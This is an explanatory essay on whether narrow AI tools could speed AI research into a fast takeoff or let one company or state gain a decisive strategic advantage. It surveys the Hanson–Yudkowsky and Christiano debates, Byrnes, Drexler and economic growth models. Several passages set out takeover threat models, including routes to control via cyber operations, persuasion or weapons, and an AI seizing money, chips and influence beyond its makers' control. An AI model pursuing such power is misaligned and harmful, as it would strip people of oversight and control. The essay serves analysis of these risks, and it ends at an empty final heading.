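# Could Narrow AI Tools Speed Up AI Research or Let One Actor Take Control?

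## What is meant by narrow tools, takeoff and decisive advantage

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI that is highly capable in one field or task, such as chess, and weak or useless outside it. Most writing about the dangers of advanced AI is about what would happen if general systems, which can do a wide range of cognitive work even if their skill is uneven, came to far exceed people. Less has been written about whether a narrow system could have consequences on the same scale, either by speeding up the development of more powerful AI or by giving the company, state or group that owns it control over all others.

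Suppose a company owns a system that writes the code for training AI models better than any engineer, but is ordinary at everything else. The company can probably build its next model sooner. It still needs chips, data and people to decide which experiments to run, so the time it saves depends on how much of the work was coding. Now suppose the system is instead superhuman at finding software flaws. The company could repair its own products, sell what it finds, or break into the networks of its rivals and perhaps of governments. It is much less obvious whether repeated break-ins would ever give the company lasting power over anyone.

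### Narrow and general systems

Narrowness is a matter of degree. The entry on narrow AI at LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI, gives chess and driving as typical domains. It places large language models, which learn from and produce text, some way towards the general end because text is such a large domain.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks, offers a more exact scheme that rates performance and generality separately. Performance is measured against people who already have the relevant skill. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one at least the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one at least the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Generality is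 the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level.

The chess engine Stockfish is superhuman and narrow on this scheme. So is AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, and does so more accurately than the most capable scientists, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, went into the general column but on its lowest rung for AI, "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person. It was already competent at short essays and simple programs. (The rating is a historical one; language models have improved a great deal since.)

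A general system is rated by the level it reaches on most tasks, so it can be far better at a few. If "ordinary at everything else" means as good as an ordinary person, the company's coding system may therefore be a middling general system that is exceptionally good at one task. If it can do nothing except work on training code, it is narrow in the way that Stockfish is, and people have to do all the other work.

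### Narrow systems and tools

Here, a tool is a system that people direct and that does not act on its own. A narrow system need not be a tool. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction, as distinct from generality. It also rates efficacy, how much a system can change its surroundings, and gives more weight to physical surroundings than to simulated ones or those the system can affect only through people. Its ratings of four systems show that these properties are only weakly related. Higher numbers mean more of the property.

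| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, used only for chat | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to other software | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The car is the most autonomous of the four, although it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, advise and write code, but a person had to start each task and check the result. Efficacy also depends on the setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile once its developers connect it to other software. For example, two flaw-finding systems might run on the same model, though one prints a list for an engineer and the other can log in to remote machines.

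A tool need not be narrow. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay on what to build in place of AGI, uses "tool AI" for a combination of narrow AI, general-purpose AI of about human ability, and guaranteed control, and gives advanced coding assistants and research tools as examples. A narrow tool is strong in one field, and people decide what to do with its output. The actor who might gain control with such a tool is its owner. Much of the literature is about AI with its own goals, and arguments about such AI do not automatically apply to a company with a good program.

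### Takeoff and its three properties

Takeoff is the transition from AI that helps people to AI that far exceeds them. Writers often call it "fast" or "slow", which combines three separate properties. Speed is how much calendar time the transition takes. Continuity is whether capability follows a trend or suddenly departs from it. Concentration is how much of the gain goes to a single project.

The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to separate the speed of AI progress from its continuity. It defines a discontinuity as a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a step in AI capability or in the rate at which that capability changes. A fast takeoff does not require a discontinuity, because hyperbolic growth is enough. According to the essay, world economic output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic curve. When a quantity y grows exponentially (dy/dt = ky, where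 k is a constant), every doubling takes equally long. Under hyperbolic growth, for instance dy/dt = ky², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and y approaches infinity at a finite date without any discontinuity. No real quantity can become infinite, so the pattern must eventually fail, but y can grow a great deal before then.

Guns improved continuously and, in the later stages, fast. Early guns were worse weapons than crossbows. The 15th-century arquebus was easier to use and did more damage, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. The musket came next, and later the rifle. Individual inventions appeared quickly, but there was no jump in the overall progress, even though it sped up dramatically during the Industrial Revolution. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, arrived abruptly, because a chain reaction does not occur until many separate advances are in place. Powered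 flight also arrived abruptly, which the essay attributes largely to how few people were working on it.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adopts the researcher Paul Christiano's view of takeoff. Christiano expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI. His example is AI that could produce 50% economic growth coming before AI that could produce 100%, and he thinks the gap between them is likely to be years. The takeoff would still be continuous if the gap were only months, because the definition does not depend on its length.

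Progress can also be fast and spread among many. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following September Morris and colleagues could place Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 in the same category. The category is broad and hides real differences in quality, but three companies had systems in it within a year. Even when progress is continuous, one project can increase its lead if it starts somewhat ahead, keeps its own innovations secret and continues to use everyone else's published work.

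The economist Robin Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean how much of the value of innovation comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. When innovation is very lumpy, a single discovery can produce a jump in progress, and whoever makes the discovery holds most of the gain, at least until others copy it.

### Uplift and bottlenecks

Uplift is the factor by which a tool speeds up a specified piece of work. The work has to be specified because a tool that makes an engineer ten times faster at writing code does not make a laboratory ten times faster at producing new models. The difference comes from bottlenecks, which are steps that the tool does not speed up and that therefore limit the speed of the whole process.

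Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If a task takes up a share p of the original time and a tool makes it s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If coding takes 40% of the time needed to develop a model (an invented figure), a tool that makes coding ten times faster would make the whole job about 1.56 times faster. A tool that wrote code instantly would make it 1.67 times faster, which is the limit for any coding tool. This calculation assumes that the steps follow one another and that the mix of work stays the same. The mix may change, because a laboratory that could produce code almost instantly might redesign its research to use more code and less of whatever is scarce.

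*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* applies the law to AI companies in one of its scenarios. The companies face few barriers to using AI and use it wherever they can in their own work, but tasks that AI doesn't help much with limit the benefit. These tasks include the conceptual breakthroughs that further progress depends on.

### Decisive and major strategic advantage

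The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means technological and other advantages large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom had an AI in mind as the holder, but others apply the term to people. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) uses it for the position that some experts expect the first state or company with superintelligent AI to reach. In that position, the state or company could disable every opponent's defences using few resources and at little risk to itself, and then keep the resulting order in place.

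How much capability a decisive advantage requires depends on the rest of the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because a dominant actor may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

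Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, defines a major strategic advantage, a lower bar than a decisive one, as an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An attacker who killed that many people but died in the process would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

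The weaker notion matters more for narrow systems than for superintelligence, which is assumed to have whatever abilities a takeover requires. Ruling the world requires many abilities at once, because someone has to disarm rivals, keep them disarmed, secure the obedience of a very large number of people and notice new threats in time. A system that excels in one field can do at most part of this. But mass harm may require only one ability, as Sotala argues about biological warfare, cyber warfare and social manipulation, though with general AI in mind.

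Some of the cases that people worry about fit neither term. A company that used a persuasion system to take over one country's government without bloodshed would control a great many people, but under the strict definitions it would have neither kind of advantage.

### Three routes

In the breakthrough route, which is the older picture of a fast takeoff, one project finds an unusually large innovation and gets far ahead before the others can respond. The innovation might produce most of the gain by itself or be the missing piece that makes several earlier ones work together, as with the nuclear chain reaction. This route requires that advances this large are still possible in AI, which Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about. It also requires that one project makes the advance well before the rest, and that the rest cannot quickly copy it.

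In the research-tool route, AI tools speed up AI research, the research yields better tools, and the cycle repeats, so no single discovery has to be large. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says AI somewhat beyond the level of a junior researcher could seriously accelerate the work through speed, low cost and "narrow superhumanness". For a fast takeoff, the tools must speed up the steps that take most of the time, because those steps would otherwise limit the pace of the whole process. A better coding tool must also lead to improvements in the next coding tool, and these improvements must not shrink too quickly from one round to the next. For one project to get far ahead, it must keep its tools, or their benefits, from its competitors. Amadori and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which AI does most or all of the research and even a small initial lead keeps growing.

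In the direct-control route, one actor gains control by using a narrow system in a field such as cyber operations, persuasion, surveillance or weapons, without first using it to improve AI. This could give the actor a decisive advantage before any runaway improvement if AI becomes better at taking over the world than at programming AI, a point that *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (AlexMennen, 2017) makes about AI systems with goals of their own. For a human owner to gain control this way, the system must be good enough in its field to beat others' defences there, and the owner must be able to turn success in that field into control outside it. Rivals must also lack an equivalent system for long enough. AlexMennen expects such an advantage to build up more slowly than one that follows runaway improvement, which makes it more likely that several AIs would have a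 decisive advantage over humanity but not over one another.

An actor might also combine routes. For example, the owner of the coding system could use it to build the flaw-finding system. In what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, automated AI research and new military technology together produce a decisive advantage.

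## Takeoff from one large innovation, and the case for many small ones

People have argued about the breakthrough route longest. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, and that the first such system would get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected many firms and systems to share the gains. He also expected the first AIs to be uploads of human brains, a technology that has advanced much more slowly than machine learning. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thinks this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. He describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradual side because of Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

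### One change in design

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed that essay, Yudkowsky repeatedly brought up the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution cannot have added many genes between the two species, and by his estimate chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery in a human brain. The human brain evolved for tasks like chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet it can also master the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed for a nuclear power station. Yudkowsky infers that a small change to the design of a mind can open up a very large number of fields at once. A project that found the corresponding change in AI would have a system that was good at almost everything, including AI research.

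An AI of this kind could be improved in ways that were unavailable to evolution. Its developers could give it 100 times as much hardware, and it might run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person. If it could then do more thinking than people had put into designing it, it could design a better system, which could do the same again. This cycle resembles the research-tool route, but here the large innovation comes first and the cycle only adds to an existing lead.

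Nine years after the debate, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that DeepMind's latest Go program was evidence for his side. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both. It learned without human games or hand-made descriptions of the board, and after three days of playing against itself it was better than any human. It was also the strongest version of AlphaGo up to that point.

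Hanson had argued that an AI would need a great deal of knowledge about each field, which takes a long time to build up. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Hanson had also expected an AI company to depend on components from many other firms, but Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind got ahead with a simple design, some special chips from Google and its own expertise. He added that in about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without any program improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that the speed had surprised him too, and that he would have lost money betting against it.

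### An undiscovered core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defended a version of the breakthrough view in 2025. He estimated that more than 95% of people then working on AI safety and governance thought language models were on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people in essentially every field. Byrnes thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever their developers add to them. He stated this belief without arguing for it, and his argument is about what would happen if he is right.

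Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to succeed because the human brain already does. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million broadly similar repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and that same design, unmodified, has allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Researchers have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that can do anything impressive. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

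Byrnes thinks the project that finds it will need very little else. Training GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He expects a human-level system of the new kind to need less than a thousandth of that, or about 2 × 10²², which a single gaming graphics card could perform given enough time. Once the new approach does anything impressive that points towards general intelligence, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most two calendar years. The *AI 2027* scenario also has a very fast takeoff, but it includes millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

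Byrnes's estimate is so low because he thinks the new, brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo Zero, did with chess and Go. Language models begin by imitating what people have written, so they become useful early but may struggle to go beyond human knowledge. He thinks most of the effort would go into getting a brain-like system to do serious intellectual work at all. After that, he expects a little more research and a longer training run to make it more capable than people.

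Bostrom has a simple formula that makes it easier to see how this differs from other arguments for a fast takeoff:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Many people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI researchers will increase effort even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right approach, so takeoff would be fast even if nobody increased their effort. He differs from Yudkowsky in thinking that an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at everything else, and that the important change would have happened by then.

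On this view, narrow tools therefore play a small part. Byrnes expected language models to help people find the new approach, as search engines and programming libraries do. They may bring forward the date of the discovery, which he guessed was 5 to 25 years away, but they don't determine how far ahead the finder gets. Even if a language model made the discovery by itself, he said, the more serious problem would be the system it had discovered. Yudkowsky similarly grants that narrow AI will help design chips or write software before the breakthrough, but he doesn't think this is much evidence about what comes afterwards.

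Byrnes argues that such a valuable idea could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rare, but he gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that appeared in 2025. There has long been a million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the proof could still turn out to be short. His best example is the cortex, because it shows that at least one very good learning algorithm exists that people don't understand.

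This is a fair answer to the claim that no such idea can exist, but it does less to show that one project could use the idea to get ahead of everybody else, since other manufacturers could put wheels on suitcases as soon as they had seen one. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups could train the new AI once the method was known. For one project to stay ahead, its system would have to become so capable, so quickly, that it could seize money, chips and influence before the others were ready. Byrnes expects this to happen, but he thinks the AI itself would come out ahead, and its makers might not be able to control it.

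Greenblatt also thinks that something other than language models might be better, but he expects it to arrive in weaker forms first. The core of a modern language model can be explained in about 30 pages, he says, yet getting good results from it took many years of research. The new approach might at first need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain, so it would appear in a large data centre more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine it with language models. Byrnes doubts that the combination would help, and replies that the weaker forms won't do anything that language models can't already do. Their most important disagreement is probably about whether a half-finished version would be useful.

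### Small steps with a sudden result

A half-finished atomic bomb was useless. A commenter on a blog post by Hanson pointed out that the first bomb resulted from many small improvements, and that each alone left the largest possible explosion at zero. Together they raised it to 22 kilotons of TNT.

Suppose a machine has 20 parts that each take about the same effort to develop. If every part contributes a twentieth of the machine's performance, the machine reaches 50% after ten parts and 95% after 19. If the machine needs all of its parts to work, its performance stays at zero until the twentieth part raises it to 100%. The innovations are equally small in both cases, so small innovations imply smooth progress only if they make separate contributions that add up. Yudkowsky has the second case in mind when he denies that an AI with 19 out of 20 crucial insights would have 95% of the intelligence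 of the finished system.

The example also shows that the size of an innovation is hard to define. The twentieth part looks enormous if we measure how much performance rose when it was added, but ordinary if we measure the work it took to develop. If the engineers had developed the parts in a different order, another part would have looked like the breakthrough.

Evolution seems to give a reason to doubt that intelligence has thresholds. It can only keep changes that are useful at the time, or at least harmless, so the human brain is probably the result of many improvements that each helped a little. But people who copy the brain may not copy its parts in the order they evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece was in place.

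There can also be a threshold in a process that feeds on itself. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron leads on average to k new neutrons in the next generation, so a reaction that begins with N₀ neutrons has

N₀ × kⁿ

of them after n generations. Let N₀ be 1,000 and n be 10,000. If k is 0.999, the reaction has died out by then. If k is 1.001, there are about 22 million neutrons. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed this case because Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees about the order, but thinks that the two may be separated by a tiny difference in design and a very large difference in results.

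How suddenly this would happen depends on how long each generation takes. With k at 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles in 693 generations, which a reactor gets through very quickly. If a generation were a month of AI research, the same doubling would take nearly 58 years. A fast takeoff of this kind therefore requires either short research cycles or a value of k that soon rises well above 1.

A threshold also doesn't guarantee that one project gets ahead. If everyone has the first 19 parts, whoever finds the twentieth keeps an advantage only until the others find or copy it. The lead is more secure if nobody else knows how to put the parts together. Yudkowsky thinks this happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Most of its ideas had precedents elsewhere in AI, he says, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them, and the result shocked specialists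 in the field.

### Many small innovations

Hanson agrees that the world would change rapidly once AI could replace most workers, but he doubts that the change would be concentrated in one place. A single team could get far ahead only if AI progress came in unusually large steps, and Hanson says a vast literature on innovation shows that most of the value usually lies in many small advances. He thinks the same has been true of computer science so far. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, and has suggested using citation counts to test whether machine learning is another.

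On this view, narrow tools are the normal form of progress. Computer scientists have found many simple methods that do a particular job far better than people, such as sorting lists or predicting one quantity from others. Each is useful in many places, but none has given its inventor control of the economy. Hanson expects more such methods, and expects many firms to combine them into products.

Hanson sees AlphaGo Zero the same way, as an impressive new tool added to several such tools we already had. He says that most real problems need complicated combinations of simple tools, and that the main difficulty in software is managing this complexity. He thinks the relevant question is how fast one system could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, and that we learn little about this from success at Go. Yudkowsky had already conceded that Go is a closed system in which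 a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

Hanson's other reply was that a single large advance in AI shouldn't change our estimate of how advances are distributed in size by much. He compared it to a single very large earthquake, which shouldn't much change our estimate for earthquakes because a few large ones are to be expected. To use invented figures, suppose that a lumpy field has a 90% chance of producing an advance like AlphaGo Zero in a given decade, and that a less lumpy field has a 60% chance. When the advance arrives, the odds in favour of the lumpy hypothesis go up by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A second, independent advance would bring the factor to 2.25. When Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending, one of Hanson's answers was two large advances in a row.

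The reply works well against the claim that AlphaGo Zero settled the matter, but less well against Yudkowsky's more specific points. Seismologists have records of many earthquakes, while we have only a short history of AI to estimate from. And if somebody claims that programs need human knowledge to play Go well, a single program that plays well without it refutes the claim, whatever the distribution of large advances. But Hanson's claim was about the whole economy, and most of the work in it can't be practiced millions of times under exact rules.

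### Lumpy innovations and lumpy tasks

So far, lumpiness has referred to innovations. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* distinguishes this from the lumpiness of tasks. A task is lumpy in his sense if dividing it among several systems is much less efficient than giving all of it to one. Either kind of lumpiness can occur without the other. For example, one brilliant discovery might produce a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, which would be a lumpy innovation but not a lumpy task. A task could also be lumpy without any lumpy innovation, if thousands of small improvements went into one large model that translates, writes code and gives legal advice, because all of these require the same knowledge of the world.

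The distinction came out of a report by Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many specific services from separate suppliers. Hanson quotes several critics who think that unified systems would win. Rohin Shah observes that in deep learning, training one system to do a whole job has tended to work better than combining separate parts. He expects the services to come first and a unified agent to do better at most tasks later. Peter McCluskey, who is more sympathetic to Drexler, thinks a project to cure cancer might take hours or even months longer if people had to divide it into narrow goals and check each one, instead of leaving everything to a single agent.

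Hanson answers with the economics of firms. Marx and Engels predicted that each industry would end up with one monopolist and that these monopolists would merge. Hanson says most scholars today don't expect unregulated firms to become that large, because a firm gains from doing a job itself only when the job needs close coordination with the rest of its work or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise the firm does better to buy from someone else. He expects much the same of AI systems, and thinks his opponents underestimate how much internal structure future systems will have.

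Language models have since taken on many jobs that used to have their own programs, which is some evidence for Shah's side. This doesn't count against Hanson's claim about innovations, because a single model can do many jobs and still improve by small steps at several companies. But it does matter to the owners of narrow tools. If most tasks need separate systems, the company in our earlier example has the best coding system and must buy everything else. If one general model can do most tasks, whoever has the best one may well have the best coding system too.

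### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, however innovations are distributed. He thinks the earlier, slightly worse system will already have transformed the world, because investors will have had reason to fund it. If someone could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that could only transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to military power. A system that would give its owner a decisive advantage should have a predecessor that gives someone a fairly large advantage, which they could use against the project trying to catch up.

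Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% that was usual when he and Yudkowsky spoke. He expects that at some point people and AI together will be twice as good at advancing AI as people would be alone. AI might then take another six months to double the speed of research again, and three months for the doubling after that, as in the hyperbolic growth described earlier. He objects to the idea that AI will leap from contributing almost nothing to improving itself in days. He guesses that around the time AI overtakes human researchers, its impact will take about a year to double.

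Narrow tools are central to this picture because they are the slightly worse systems. Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and thought they would speed up programming very significantly before anything dramatic happened. He counted progress as doubled only when the whole field produced twice as much, even with its bottlenecks.

Christiano explains the abrupt jump from chimpanzees to humans by saying that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. A quality that isn't selected for can change abruptly, but AI developers will select for usefulness at every stage. Yudkowsky finds this unconvincing because it explains why AI might be different without showing that it will be. The discussion *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* replies that simple changes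 with large effects very probably existed for chimpanzees, so what matters for AI is whether developers will overlook similar changes until late. If they search constantly, they will find each change early, when the rest of the system is still too weak for it to have a dramatic effect.

This is also the most plausible reply to the example of the bomb. Christiano accepts that individual projects often fail until someone adds a missing part, but he doesn't expect this of the best systems in a large industry, because their developers have already tried the easy improvements. He thinks Go was different because few people had worked on it. He says AlphaGo improved so quickly because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and that the jump was still worth only a few years of normal progress. Greenblatt adds that chess and Go programs took many years to get from ordinary human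 play to the level of the best players.

Yudkowsky answers that the money may be going to the wrong approaches. Nobody surpassed the Wright brothers by spending more on travelling machines in general, and when DeepMind built AlphaGo, other companies were investing billions in improving other kinds of software. A very large AI industry could likewise overlook the one approach that matters, and a small group could spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else had spent a tenth of that. He accepts that some industries, such as chip manufacturing, advance by many small steps with every competitor pursuing the right approach, but he considers them unusual. Even in chip manufacturing, the leading company has sometimes been well ahead.

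Christiano has said he would move towards the opposing view if AI research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a single year. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or are unable to, and then one day start using it, because the unused improvements would all take effect at once. In both cases, progress would be abrupt because the effort put into AI research had increased abruptly.

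Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a test. Christiano offered to bet on Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. He expected its revenue to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky had no definite competing prediction, because his view allows both stagnation and a sudden leap. In another conversation that November, they discussed EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games. Yudkowsky thought its reported results might refute Christiano's view of present-day AI outright, though two weeks earlier he had noted a small piece of evidence on Christiano's side. Yudkowsky's view rules out very little before the final leap, so it is hard to refute and gains little support from ordinary progress.

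### Slow adoption

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave another reason to expect gradual change. They regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. Inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate steps, and adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the machines and the work. Safety testing and regulation add further delays in fields such as medicine.

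Narayanan and Kapoor treat narrow tools as products that spread only as fast as users adopt them. A sudden improvement in what a tool can do need not change the economy suddenly, and other companies have time to develop something similar while customers are still learning to use the first version.

Yudkowsky accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. In his exchange with Christiano, he said that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that nearly all the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would change little. He therefore expects the economy to look ordinary until an AI is powerful enough to get around institutions altogether, so slow growth beforehand would not be evidence against a breakthrough. Christiano replied that there is plenty of room for growth in factories, robots, solar panels and computers, and that some countries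 will allow it. He added that wide adoption need not involve many people, since Google and similar companies could grow to 10–20% of the American economy largely by using AI themselves.

Slow adoption is least likely to delay progress inside the companies that develop AI. A laboratory can use a better coding tool on its next model without waiting for a regulator's approval or for a customer to build a new kind of factory. Slow adoption elsewhere would still reduce the tool's revenue, and so the number of chips the laboratory can buy.

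## The case that research tools alone could produce a fast takeoff

The research-tool route doesn't require the kind of discovery that Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), the report that prompted Hanson to write about lumpy tasks, set out an early version of the argument that tools could be enough. It describes services that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text. AI research also consists of jobs, so services can take over more and more of it, including developing new services.

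### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler argues that AI progress could speed up without the single AI of the older picture, which rewrites its own program, becomes more intelligent as a result, and then rewrites the program again. A company with software that can improve AI systems could apply it to whichever systems it likes, and progress would speed up whether or not any of them was an agent with goals. People would still choose what to develop, and they could monitor the work from outside the main research loop, which Drexler thinks need not slow it down. He doesn't regard this as safe in itself, since AI services could help somebody build a dangerous agent or do harm directly.

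Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes the early stages of this process. For each new family of neural networks, people used to work out by hand how a small change in each connection would affect the network's errors. Theano, a programming library, and its successors automated this mathematics, which let many more people work in the field. Other programs choose the settings for a training run, often with about a tenth of the computation needed to try every combination. These tools are very narrow, and researchers have to connect them. But coordinating tools is also a task, so Drexler thinks a collection of tools can be general even if no single tool is. He adds that language models are already useful as coordinators because they can interpret requests, use other programs and review the results.

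Drexler expects many small gains to compound, with no sudden leap. He thinks removing one bottleneck changes little, but removing all of them would be revolutionary.

### What a partial speed-up is worth

Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster, shows why. Suppose a research project has five steps that take equal time, and a tool makes one of them ten times faster. The whole project becomes 1.22 times faster. Two such tools, each for a different step, make it 1.56 times faster, as in the earlier example where coding took 40% of the time. Three tools make it 2.17 times faster, four 3.57 times and five 10 times. The fifth tool is no better than the first, but adding it makes the project 2.8 times faster because the last slow step was taking up 71% of the remaining time.

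These figures assume a fixed mix of work. They also assume that time saved on one step can go to the others, which may not be true in a laboratory with separate teams. Suppose that 40 people write code, 60 do everything else, and the coders become ten times faster. If nobody changes jobs, the laboratory completes no more projects than before, because each project still needs as much work from the other 60. If the coders can retrain, the laboratory can keep about six of them and move the rest to other work, which raises its output by the full factor of 1.56.

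The laboratory gains more if it can also change the mix, for example by running many cheap automated tests in place of some of the careful thought that used to come first. Economists often assume that output is proportional to

(coding)^0.4 × (other work)^0.6.

Under this assumption, ten times as much coding multiplies output by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Output is also no longer capped at 1.67 times its original level, and making coding 1,000 times faster would multiply it by about 16. So the same tool could leave output unchanged, or multiply it by 1.56 or 2.5, depending on how the laboratory can rearrange its work.

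### A one-off gain and a loop

A single multiplier doesn't tell us what happens next, because faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation and apply it to AI. With a separate factor for tools, the model is

g = θ × m × L^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of software, and doubling it halves the computation developers need to train a system of the same capability. The growth rate of A is g, L is the amount of research labour, and m is how much tools multiply the results of that labour. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how much additional researchers help. Doubling their number doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent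 β describes how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless the company adds labour or better tools.

Suppose β is 1, and A doubles every year because the company keeps hiring. The company then acquires a tool with m = 1.5 that never improves. Growth is 50% faster at first, but the company reaches the harder problems sooner, so growth falls back towards its old rate. After one year, A is 1.25 times what it would have been without the tool, and after two years 1.38 times. The ratio approaches 1.5. At one doubling a year, progress by a factor of 1.5 takes about seven months, so in the long run the company reaches each level of A about seven months earlier than it would have without the tool.

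In general, a fixed tool leaves A higher by a factor of m^(1/β). The same tool would give a lead of about 14 months if β were 0.5, and three and a half months if β were 2. A lead of several months may matter a great deal to a competitor, but it doesn't keep growing.

Suppose instead that AI does all the research, and that doubling A allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips. L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ/β is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, even with no additional people or chips, but if it is less than 1, progress slows down. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast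 enough.

A tool might also improve as the research advances but help with only part of it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computation for that process almost to nothing, the total can only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A spurt can also end because the process reaches a natural limit. For example, a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

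A narrow tool of fixed quality can therefore make a takeoff happen sooner, but it can't keep accelerating progress. Progress keeps accelerating only if the tools improve as the research does and together cover the steps that would otherwise hold it up. Drexler's collection of services might meet both conditions even though each service is narrow. The coding system in our earlier example wouldn't meet them by itself unless coding were almost all of the work.

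### Estimates of the loop

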